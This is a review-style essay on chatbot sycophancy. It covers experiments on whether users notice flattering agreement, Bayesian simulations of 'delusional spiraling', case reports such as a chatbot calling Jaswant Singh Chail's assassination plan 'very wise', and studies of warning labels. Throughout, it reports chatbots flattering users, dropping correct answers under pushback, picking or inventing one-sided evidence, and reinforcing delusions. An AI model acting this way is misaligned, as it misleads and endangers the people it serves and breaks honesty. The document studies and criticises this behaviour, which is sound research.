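The effect is small. Only the contrast between the rows is statistically significant, and judging by the reported margins of error, neither row would be convincing on its own. But participants' comments fit the pattern. In the group that got both praise and agreement, 26 people expressed skepticism, a little under half if the four groups were the same size. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man". With the neutral tone, a 26-year-old man noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him, but he thought this was because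 he was making good points, not because it was programmed to agree. It was programmed to agree, though his points may also have been good.

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one version. The table shows how the versions behaved in separate tests and how people rated them. Ratings were on five-point scales and are shown as differences from those of the version that judged claims on their merits.

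| Instructions to the model | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge claims on their merits | 19% | 82% | – | – |
| None | 25% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 41% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Put agreement first | 63% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

From the second row to the fourth, the model's accuracy under pressure fell from 60% to 9%, but people's ratings hardly changed. People trusted the default version more than the one that judged claims on their merits, and their trust in the default version did not differ significantly from their trust in either sycophantic one. If people could sense that a chatbot would agree with anything, they should have rated the version in the last row lower.

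With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences. The participants discussed policy questions, whereas the accuracy figures come from factual ones, so nobody in the study saw the model abandon a correct answer. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the first version because it disagreed with them or because of how it did so. That version did have a useful effect, in that people were less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the default version.

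### What gives flattery away

Effusive praise is the clearest sign that agreement is meant to please. In 2025, after a public backlash, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it called "overly flattering or agreeable". Many of Sun and Wang's participants became suspicious when agreement came with compliments. But tone is a poor guide to whether agreement is deserved. The woman might distrust a chatbot that called a good plan brave, but trust one that calmly gave her two one-sided reasons for a bad plan.

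People might also notice when a chatbot reverses its position. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the agreeing chatbot moved from a balanced overview to the participant's side within a few messages. When asked whether the chatbot's opinions had seemed to change to match theirs, participants gave it an average of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for a chatbot that never took a side. They noticed the difference only faintly, and were about as likely to think the steady chatbot was adjusting to them as not. A 69-year-old man whose chatbot had instructions to support his opinion wrote that it had "pleasantly countered" his statements. The reversals in the tests of quarrels and feedback were much larger, but an ordinary user sees only one side of them. A woman who asks about a quarrel with her brother would have to read his conversation to find out that the chatbot would have cleared him too.

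When errors can be checked, people who know the subject probably catch them more easily, but beginners may not, because they usually come to the chatbot to learn what they would need to know to see that it is wrong to agree with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 novices find faults in machine learning models, a task where a wrong idea eventually shows up in the results. Each person worked with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. When using the highly sycophantic chatbot, people were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time relying on unhelpful answers. Most of them didn't detect the excessive sycophancy, even though they had a second chatbot to compare it with.

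Some people can tell when a chatbot is agreeing to please them. In *AI Sycophancy* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana analyzed Reddit discussions and found users comparing different chatbots' answers and testing a single chatbot for inconsistency, much as Plutarch recommended. Those discussions can show how people detect sycophancy but not how many do, because people who don't notice it wouldn't post about it. Some users, particularly those who were isolated or coping with trauma, valued the sycophancy as emotional support.

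Noticing sycophancy may not protect people from it either. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* measured how much sycophancy learners perceived in their AI tools. Those who perceived more also reported weaker control over their studying and, along with it, more dependence on AI. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who depend heavily on a chatbot have more chances to see it flatter them.

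Quiet agreement about a personal matter is the hardest to judge, because there is no gushing praise, no earlier position for the chatbot to abandon, and no known answer to check its reply against. The woman's question about her job was of this kind. The word "brave" could have made her suspicious, but nothing about the two reasons would have.

None of these experiments gave people a mixture of earned and unearned agreement and asked them to sort one from the other, which is what the opening section's standard requires. They show that people trust agreeable chatbots, think them fair and often fail to mention any flattery. Someone could do all of that and still perform better than chance in a sorting test. (A later section covers work that compares users' own judgments with those of outside readers, and attempts to warn people.)

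### Approval in real conversations

In experiments, people talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, usually about a topic someone else chose. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied use outside the laboratory by having an AI system analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might lead users to a distorted picture of reality, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values.

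Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the worst cases, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them or that they had a grand identity. In others, it judged the character of people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote complete personal messages that users then seemed to send word for word.

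Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a greater potential for this kind of distortion received more approval than others. This agrees with the laboratory findings, and it comes from conversations people started for their own reasons. But few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. A thumbs-up also doesn't show that someone was fooled, because people can enjoy validation even when they recognize it as validation. An AI system labeled the conversations by reading transcripts, and most of its labels describe only a risk of distortion, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

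A small number of conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and should have trusted their own instincts. Approval fell below the usual level among people who had acted in this way or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it kept rating their conversations favorably. Unlike someone who regrets a message, a person who still holds a false belief hasn't found out that Claude was wrong.

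## What happens when a machine hands a person's own view back as support?

People mistook their own views for someone else's long before chatbots existed. A clear example is *facilitated communication*, a technique that the teacher Rosemary Crossley devised for people who have difficulty communicating because of conditions such as autism or cerebral palsy. A helper steadies the person's hand at a keyboard while the person supposedly types. Clients who had never spoken seemed to write sentences and even long reports.

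In 1993, researchers played separate questions to helpers and clients through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions the helpers had heard. In other tests, clients saw an object while the helper was away and afterwards couldn't describe it through the keyboard. The helpers had been writing the messages themselves, yet hundreds reported a strong impression that the words came from the client. It is unlikely that so many were lying.

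### Answering on someone else's behalf

In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) ran five experiments to find out how this could happen. They first tested whether people can keep what they know out of their answers by playing 28 yes-or-no questions to 64 Harvard students and telling them to answer at random. The students correctly answered 82% of the easy questions, such as "Does a triangle have 3 sides?", and 54% of the hard ones. In a second experiment, a $50 prize for the most random answers made no difference.

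Next, 19 students played the helper to a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Each student placed one finger on a "yes" key and another on a "no" key, and the partner rested two fingers on the student's. The student had to press whichever key the partner seemed to want. Both wore headphones, but the partner heard no questions, so the partner's fingers couldn't convey any answers. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right. When the experimenters asked who had influenced the answers, students gave the partner 36% of the credit on average. Every student gave the partner some credit, and six gave the partner more than half.

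Students' beliefs about the technique affected how they assigned credit, but not how well they answered. In another experiment, some watched a documentary edited to make facilitated communication look effective, and others watched a version that debunked it. The two groups did about equally well on the questions. Those who had seen the favorable film gave the partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% for the others, and were more likely to report a pulse in the partner's finger just before they answered. Students who tried to empathize with a partner sitting nearby, without touching, still gave that partner 32%.

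These are partial externalization errors. Most students gave themselves more than half the credit, and some may have avoided zero only because they were unsure. The experimenters also told the students who had seen the debunking film that the technique might work with people who have no disability. Still, those students made a milder version of the mistake just after watching an explanation of it.

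The paper's title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to his trainer, who leaned forward after a question and straightened up when the horse reached the right number. The trainer kept denying his influence even after investigators explained it to him. A chatbot is more like the horse than the silent partner, because it produces its own answer and the user's inclination affects that answer. The woman with the job can be right that the chatbot recommended leaving and still not realize that she prompted the recommendation.

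### How much should agreement count?

Suppose the woman is 60% sure that leaving is right, and the chatbot agrees. How sure should she be now? That depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to agree with her if she is right than if she is wrong, which is the *likelihood ratio* of its agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies her odds by this ratio:

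$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a person is 60% confident that her view is right, her odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the chatbot would agree with her whether or not she is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should stay at 60% however often it agrees.

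Now suppose she thinks the machine agrees with people 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. The ratio is then 2, so her odds rise to 3 and she becomes 75% sure. If she asks three times and counts the replies as independent, she doubles her odds three times, to 12, and becomes about 92% sure.

She might also allow a 50% chance that the chatbot always agrees. Averaging the two possibilities, she would expect it to agree 90% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong. The ratio is about 1.29, so one agreement still raises her confidence that she is right to about 66%.

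| What she believes about the chatbot | After one agreement | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always agrees | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It agrees with 80% of people who are right and 40% of people who are wrong | 75% | 92% | over 99% |
| There is an even chance of either | 66% | 68% | 62% |

The last row rises and then falls because an honest adviser would rarely agree ten times in a row. The streak should make her suspect flattery, and by the tenth agreement she should be about 94% sure that the chatbot always agrees. She will reach that conclusion only if she remembers that all the replies came from the same chatbot, which may be a flatterer. If she treats each reply as having its own 50% chance of being flattery, three agreements raise her confidence in her view to 76%.

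The middle row is also correct only if each reply is an independent judgment. Three replies in one conversation come from the same model and are based on the same one-sided account of her job, so the second and third may add almost nothing, even if the chatbot is honest. In that case she should stop near 75%.

If an adviser's agreement raises her confidence, its disagreement must lower it. With the 80% and 40% figures, disagreement would lower her confidence to 33%. She should expect agreement 64% of the time and disagreement 36% of the time, and the average of the two results, weighted by those chances, is exactly the 60% she started with. If she knows before a conversation that it will leave her more confident, she is counting something as evidence that isn't.

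To do this sum, she needs to know how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong, and she can't learn that from her own conversations unless she later finds out which of her views were mistaken. A chatbot's reply also usually contains more than a verdict, and any facts she can check may deserve some weight even if its agreement deserves none.

### True examples chosen to fit

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. The chatbot chooses examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, though the examples themselves can be accurate.

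In their model, a person has some initial evidence, $d_0$, and believes each hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She tells the chatbot one of these hypotheses, $h^*$, and receives an example, $d_1$. She then updates in the usual way:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

Suppose a person updates her belief in a hypothesis, $h^*$, by treating each example she sees as a random draw from the world. If the examples are random draws, over many rounds they favor whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. But a sycophantic chatbot draws examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution expected if her hypothesis were true. These eventually favor $h^*$, so she becomes more confident in it whether or not it is true.

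Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief among people who start with the same evidence does not change. Imagine 100 people who are each 60% sure that leaving a certain job is right. In the model, the probability that people state a hypothesis equals their confidence in it, so 60 of them tell the chatbot they should leave and 40 tell it they should stay. The chatbot gives each group examples that support what it said. After enough rounds, almost everyone is nearly certain, about 60 that they should leave and about 40 that they should stay, so the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

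The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. People usually guess a rule that is too specific, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so those tests seem to confirm the wrong answer.

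The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two. Its instructions varied between groups:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
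| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of participants who used the default chatbot ended with a wrong answer, and confidence rose on average. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they generally knew they hadn't found it.

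A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to validate people enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This is no worse than the default chatbot's result, which suggests that the choice of examples hindered people more than the praise did. Similarly, in the political conversations in the previous section, one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's views extreme.

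The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences is large and clear, but the difference in discovery between sequences chosen to fit and sequences chosen to contradict could be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those whose sequences fit their rule. The most confused people may have been the most likely to quit, but even if every dropout had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the random group would have found it.

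It is less certain that the default chatbot's behavior was sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths mention other possible causes, such as the model reading a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. The experiment also had no group that chose its own sequences. People tend to pick confirming examples on their own too, so the default chatbot may have left its users no worse off than if they had chosen the sequences themselves. But people know when they have picked a test themselves, whereas a chatbot's confirming example looks like independent evidence.

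### A simulated conversation

Three rounds with number sequences can't show how far this process might go. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds. The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

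1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and invents something if necessary.
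4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations at each rate. They counted a *catastrophic delusional spiral* whenever a user became at least 99% sure of the false claim, even if she later recovered. For a user who trusts the chatbot, each fact supporting the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, so she reaches 99% after hearing twelve more facts for the false claim than for the true one.

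With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became certain of something false (the rate was just under 1%, judging by the numbers). For a trusting user, even a sycophancy rate of 10% raised the risk significantly, and with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of users became certain of something false. The other half became equally certain of the truth because they had happened to lean that way at the start, though they had no better evidence than the users who were wrong.

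Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate. The feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's reply therefore adds to the damage that false information does by itself.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced spirals but didn't end them. Suppose the user states the false claim. Each of the chatbot's two facts has a 40% chance of supporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can therefore support her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. If it is sycophantic in more than about 42% of its replies, a user who keeps stating the false claim will hear more accurate facts that support it than accurate facts that oppose it.

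### When suspicion helps

The researchers then simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and understands how that would affect its replies, but doesn't know how often it happens. During the conversation, she works out which claim is true and how far to trust the chatbot.

Suspicion made spirals much rarer at every rate of sycophancy, and it worked best when the rate was very high. When a chatbot that could lie was sycophantic in at least 60% of its replies, the user soon noticed that its facts followed her opinions, and the rate of spirals fell. She then learned little about the question and her belief stayed near 50%, which is reasonable for someone with no reliable source. When the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that is honest half the time is informative enough to be worth listening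 to, but the user can't tell which replies are honest.

Suspicion worked less well against a chatbot that told only the truth but chose which facts to report. Spirals became more common as its sycophancy increased, and at rates of 20% or more they were clearly more common than with an impartial chatbot. For suspicious users, this truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that lied, probably because selection is harder to detect. A chatbot that invents support can supply it every time, which looks suspicious, but a truthful one sometimes has to report a fact that goes against the user, which makes it look fair.

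If the user knew that the chatbot always selected facts to please her, she could correct for it. A supportive fact would multiply her odds by only about 1.3 instead of 1.5. An unwelcome fact would count for more, dividing her odds by 2.25, because the chatbot would mention one only if it had found nothing supportive. So she should take it especially seriously when such a chatbot raises a problem with her plan.

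The remaining risk to a suspicious user is necessarily small. When an ideal reasoner who understands the situation is 99% sure of something, she is right about 99% of the time. Averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible, she can therefore become that sure of the false claim in at most about one conversation in a hundred. The title's claim about ideal reasoners is correct, but most of the dramatic results come from users who wrongly believe the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

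### What the simulation leaves out

Real people don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people should be too. They describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. But a person can also resist by reasoning badly. The stubborn man in the opening section would never spiral, because no chatbot ever sways him. The simulation shows that a spiral is possible without wishful thinking or carelessness, but it can't show that real spirals happen that way.

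The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or experiences, so everything she learns comes from the chatbot. We can use the model's numbers to estimate how much outside information would help. If a trusting user keeps stating the false claim to a chatbot that always selects its evidence but never lies, about 64 of every 100 replies support her and 36 don't, a surplus of 28. Out of 100 facts she comes across elsewhere, about 40 would support her and 60 wouldn't, a deficit of 20. One outside fact per reply would therefore only slow her slide into the false belief, but two would reverse it. If the chatbot invented its evidence, she would need more than five per reply to reverse it.

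This makes outside contact look effective, if she hears it and gives it equal weight. But someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may get far fewer than two outside facts per reply, and her friends may just be agreeing with her too.

Two other assumptions exaggerate the danger. First, the simulated chatbot always has new facts, whereas a real one discussing one woman's job would soon repeat itself, and a careful user would stop counting the repeats as evidence. Second, the simulated user states an opinion in every round. If she asked neutral questions that didn't reveal her opinion, the chatbot would have nothing to agree with.

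### Reported delusions

In the simulation, "delusional" only means very sure of a falsehood, but Chandra and colleagues had real cases in mind. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The researchers cite press reports of this case and of almost 300 others that the Human Line Project had documented.

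*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback loop to explain such cases. Psychiatrists have used the term *folie à deux* for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. In the proposed loop, a user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes surer and says more, and the chatbot bases its next reply on these messages too, which makes that reply more extreme. The loop may also strengthen the user's attachment to the chatbot and draw her away from people who would disagree. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated, or who tend to become certain on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do.

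Dohnány and colleagues ran their own test on 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with no human participants. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia about an event at the office, and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told the first copy how paranoid to act and the second which of six manners to adopt, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The result shows that this model picks up paranoia from a conversation, but it provides little evidence of how a human would respond. The researchers acknowledge this and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at mental health clinics in Britain.

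In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a delusion can be *distributed* across a person and a chatbot, just as a couple's memory of a holiday may take shape as each adds details to what the other says. She thinks that describing them as two parties infecting each other still separates them too much. Her main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen, and was arrested there. In the preceding weeks he had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and called his plan "very wise".

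According to Osler, the chatbot was a tool for developing and storing the man's plans, as a journal might have been, but it also seemed to be another person who accepted them. This made his belief feel like something he shared with someone else. Osler's account describes well how a person's own view can come back to him as support. If the chatbot was part of his thinking, though, he was wrong to count its agreement as a second opinion, just as he would have been wrong to count a journal entry as one.

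We can accept that description without deciding whether a delusion can literally extend beyond a person's head. We also can't infer from it what Chail would have done without the chatbot. Doctors judged that he had psychosis, with auditory hallucinations and delusions, and people with psychosis formed dangerous plans long before chatbots existed.

### What case reports can't establish

Journalists and some psychiatrists call such cases "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the label isn't a useful diagnosis. It covers people whose existing illness got worse as well as people who seemed to fall ill for the first time, and it can extend to people who have merely fallen in love with a chatbot. It also groups cases by what the delusion is about, although the same belief can occur in different illnesses that need different treatment. Delusions have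 long featured the technology of their day. In 1810, a patient in London believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler worry that the label will discourage people from seeking help, but they concede that an alarming name has helped put pressure on AI companies.

They also object to "AI-*induced* psychosis", because nobody has shown that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were not already at risk. Writing in May 2026, they found anecdotes, case reports and commentaries but no systematic research. A case report can show what a chatbot said, and sometimes that a person acted on it, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway, or whether early illness led them to spend their nights talking to a chatbot. It also can't separate the effect of sycophancy from the effects of lost sleep, drugs or loneliness. Even several hundred reports don't give a rate,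 because press coverage and lawsuits select the most extreme cases, many others may go unrecorded, and ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in 2025.

Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots alone could cause psychosis, we might expect many more cases, given how many people use them. This is a fair argument against a large effect but a weaker one against a small effect, because a rare side effect of a very popular product would be hard to notice unless somebody was counting cases.

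They suggest that long contact with an agreeable chatbot could still be harmful by causing *existential drift*, a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, with or without any particular false belief. Other people see the world from their own position and sometimes contradict us, which helps keep our sense of reality in line with theirs. A chatbot can feel like company without providing that check. Such drift is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and it would be harder to measure than a belief.

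Case reports don't show whether suspicion protects people either. Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was being sycophantic. So did Allan Brooks, who had become convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men kept spiraling. But newspapers would not have reported on a user who became suspicious early and stopped using the chatbot.

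## Do warnings or other checks help people tell the difference?

Unlike the stories of Torres and Brooks, an experiment can show whether suspicion protects people, because the researchers decide who gets a reason to be suspicious. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that sided with each of them.

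### Three labels on one chatbot

Each participant had been in a quarrel resembling one of four situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which had the same hidden instructions to approve of people's behavior as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

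Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows the difference between each label and no label in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Label | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
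|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | no detectable change | no detectable change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May agree even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus the harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The explicit warnings slightly reduced how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how inclined they felt to use it again. The effect on trust was *d* = 0.18, which means that if we picked at random one person who saw the warning and one who saw no label, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

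"Not reliably" is a weaker claim than "not at all", and the researchers had set a rule in advance for telling them apart. They treated 0.15 as the smallest benefit that mattered. They would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the whole interval was below a benefit of 0.15, and that it helped only if the whole interval was on the helpful side of zero.

No label passed the test for helping. For willingness to make amends, the basic label and the longest warning passed the test for making no meaningful difference, with intervals that stop at 0.14 and 0.09, but the shorter warning's interval runs to 0.17. For feeling in the right, where a negative change is helpful, the two warnings' intervals reach −0.19 and −0.20, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. The title's "but not its influence" is therefore a stronger claim than the rule allows.

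The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it sounds. The warnings significantly lowered perceived objectivity, by 0.11, but they lowered the feeling of being in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, though that drop wasn't significant. Comparing trust with willingness to make amends gives better evidence of a gap, because the longest warning left willingness to make amends almost unchanged.

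Every participant talked to the sycophantic model, so we can't say what share of its influence remained despite the labels, or whether the warnings helped anyone tell the difference. People who saw a warning correctly rated a flattering chatbot lower, but they might have rated an honest one lower too.

Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics. Ye, Kraut and Rathje report a similar result in the title of their 2026 preprint, *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*.

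### Warnings that did change opinions

Two other papers from 2026 report much better results, but their chatbots were trying to persuade people, not please them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a model that nearly always argued against their initial view. Some first read a short paragraph warning that chatbots can sound confident without being balanced, may present only one side of an issue, and can be prompted to manipulate people. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% (interval 37 to 60%) and did not significantly affect people's trust in generative AI.

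This is close to a mirror image of the labels on the sycophantic chatbot, which lowered trust and left opinions roughly alone. But "about half" describes a fairly small change. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the movement by about 2 points when the researchers pooled the results in points. (The two averages seem to weight the experiments differently, since 2 is only a quarter of 8.4.)

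Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw a prominent label saying that they were talking to a machine. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know this. Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

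| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label was practically equivalent to no label. It told people little that was new, since 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and were more aware afterwards that something had tried to persuade them.

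Part of the reason a warning worked here but not against sycophancy may be statistical. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If Orchinik and Rand's participants varied as much, the 2 points their warning removed would be a *d* of about 0.08, the same size as the change that Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions both before and after the conversation, which makes small changes easier to detect. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

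There is probably a real difference too. Someone who hears an argument against her view already wants to find fault with it and knows some arguments for her side, so a warning encourages her to do what she was already inclined to do. Someone who hears that she was right has no such motive. The experiment by Marvel and Ju supports this explanation, because it also concerned politics but used a chatbot that agreed with people. The co-writing experiments fit it less well, because warnings failed there even though the assistant's slant often opposed the writer's view.

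An explicit disclosure is also easier to write for a chatbot designed to persuade, such as a campaign's, because someone can show users its instructions. An ordinary chatbot's tendency to agree comes from its training, so an honest disclosure could at most include how often the model agreed with users in tests.

### Not noticing, and taking the credit

People show *sycophancy blindness* when they fail to notice sycophancy in their own conversation that outside readers of the transcript can see. The news site PsyPost quotes Rathje and colleagues on people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

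Half of the 24 novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* said they had noticed no difference between the more and the less sycophantic chatbot. In interviews, many of them revealed that they had noticed a difference but attributed it entirely to themselves. They thought they had known more about one of the tasks or had phrased their questions better. Participants did not say whether they thought the difference had affected their work.

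The same reasoning can make praise seem earned. If the woman writes her message carefully and gets a warm reply, she may think she got it because she explained herself clearly, much as a man in Sun and Wang's experiment thought the chatbot agreed with him because he was making good points. A label saying that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong does little to change her mind, because she doesn't think she is wrong.

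Outside readers may be able to see what users miss, but the evidence is limited. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read accounts of conflicts at work and in private life, each with a reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to fit one of five levels of validation. They could tell supportive replies from excessive ones, but this was an easy test because the replies were written to differ in exactly this way. For *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, three people, two of whom had helped write the definition they were applying, independently labeled 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Any two of them agreed 86% of the time. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67, which by convention is about the minimum for tentative conclusions.

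So careful readers can notice much, though not everything, while users often notice little. But these findings come from separate studies of different conversations, so a direct test would have users and outsiders judge the same transcripts.

Even a well-founded general suspicion of flattery doesn't show people which conversations contain it. According to a passage from Anthropic on the programmer Willison's blog, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. If the classifier was right, someone who suspected flattery in every conversation about a relationship would catch every case but be wrong three times out of four. A counterfactual definition might well count more conversations than the classifier did. A banner above every conversation can make people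 more suspicious, but it doesn't help them pick out the quarter that are sycophantic. A warning that appeared only when a classifier flagged the conversation would give them some information, though its usefulness would depend on the classifier.

Too much suspicion can also do harm, because people who responded to a warning by ignoring the chatbot would lose the information in its replies. Across 30 kinds of decision, the chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* still drew people away from their initial leanings on average, which few of the experts surveyed had predicted. More sycophancy weakened this effect, but the information in the replies generally outweighed the flattery.

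### Why suspicion may not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels affect what people think of a chatbot, while sycophancy works through how the chatbot makes them feel. None of the labels made people feel less understood, validated or cared for by the chatbot (*d* was at most 0.07). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compares agreeing chatbots with neutral ones, also finds that people value the agreeing ones more for ease and understanding than for the quality of their advice.

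This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. That two things stayed the same when the label changed doesn't show that one causes the other. The explanation also fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made people's politics more extreme, while validation mostly made the conversation enjoyable. Feeling understood may still matter more in a quarrel, where the dispute is about the user's own conduct.

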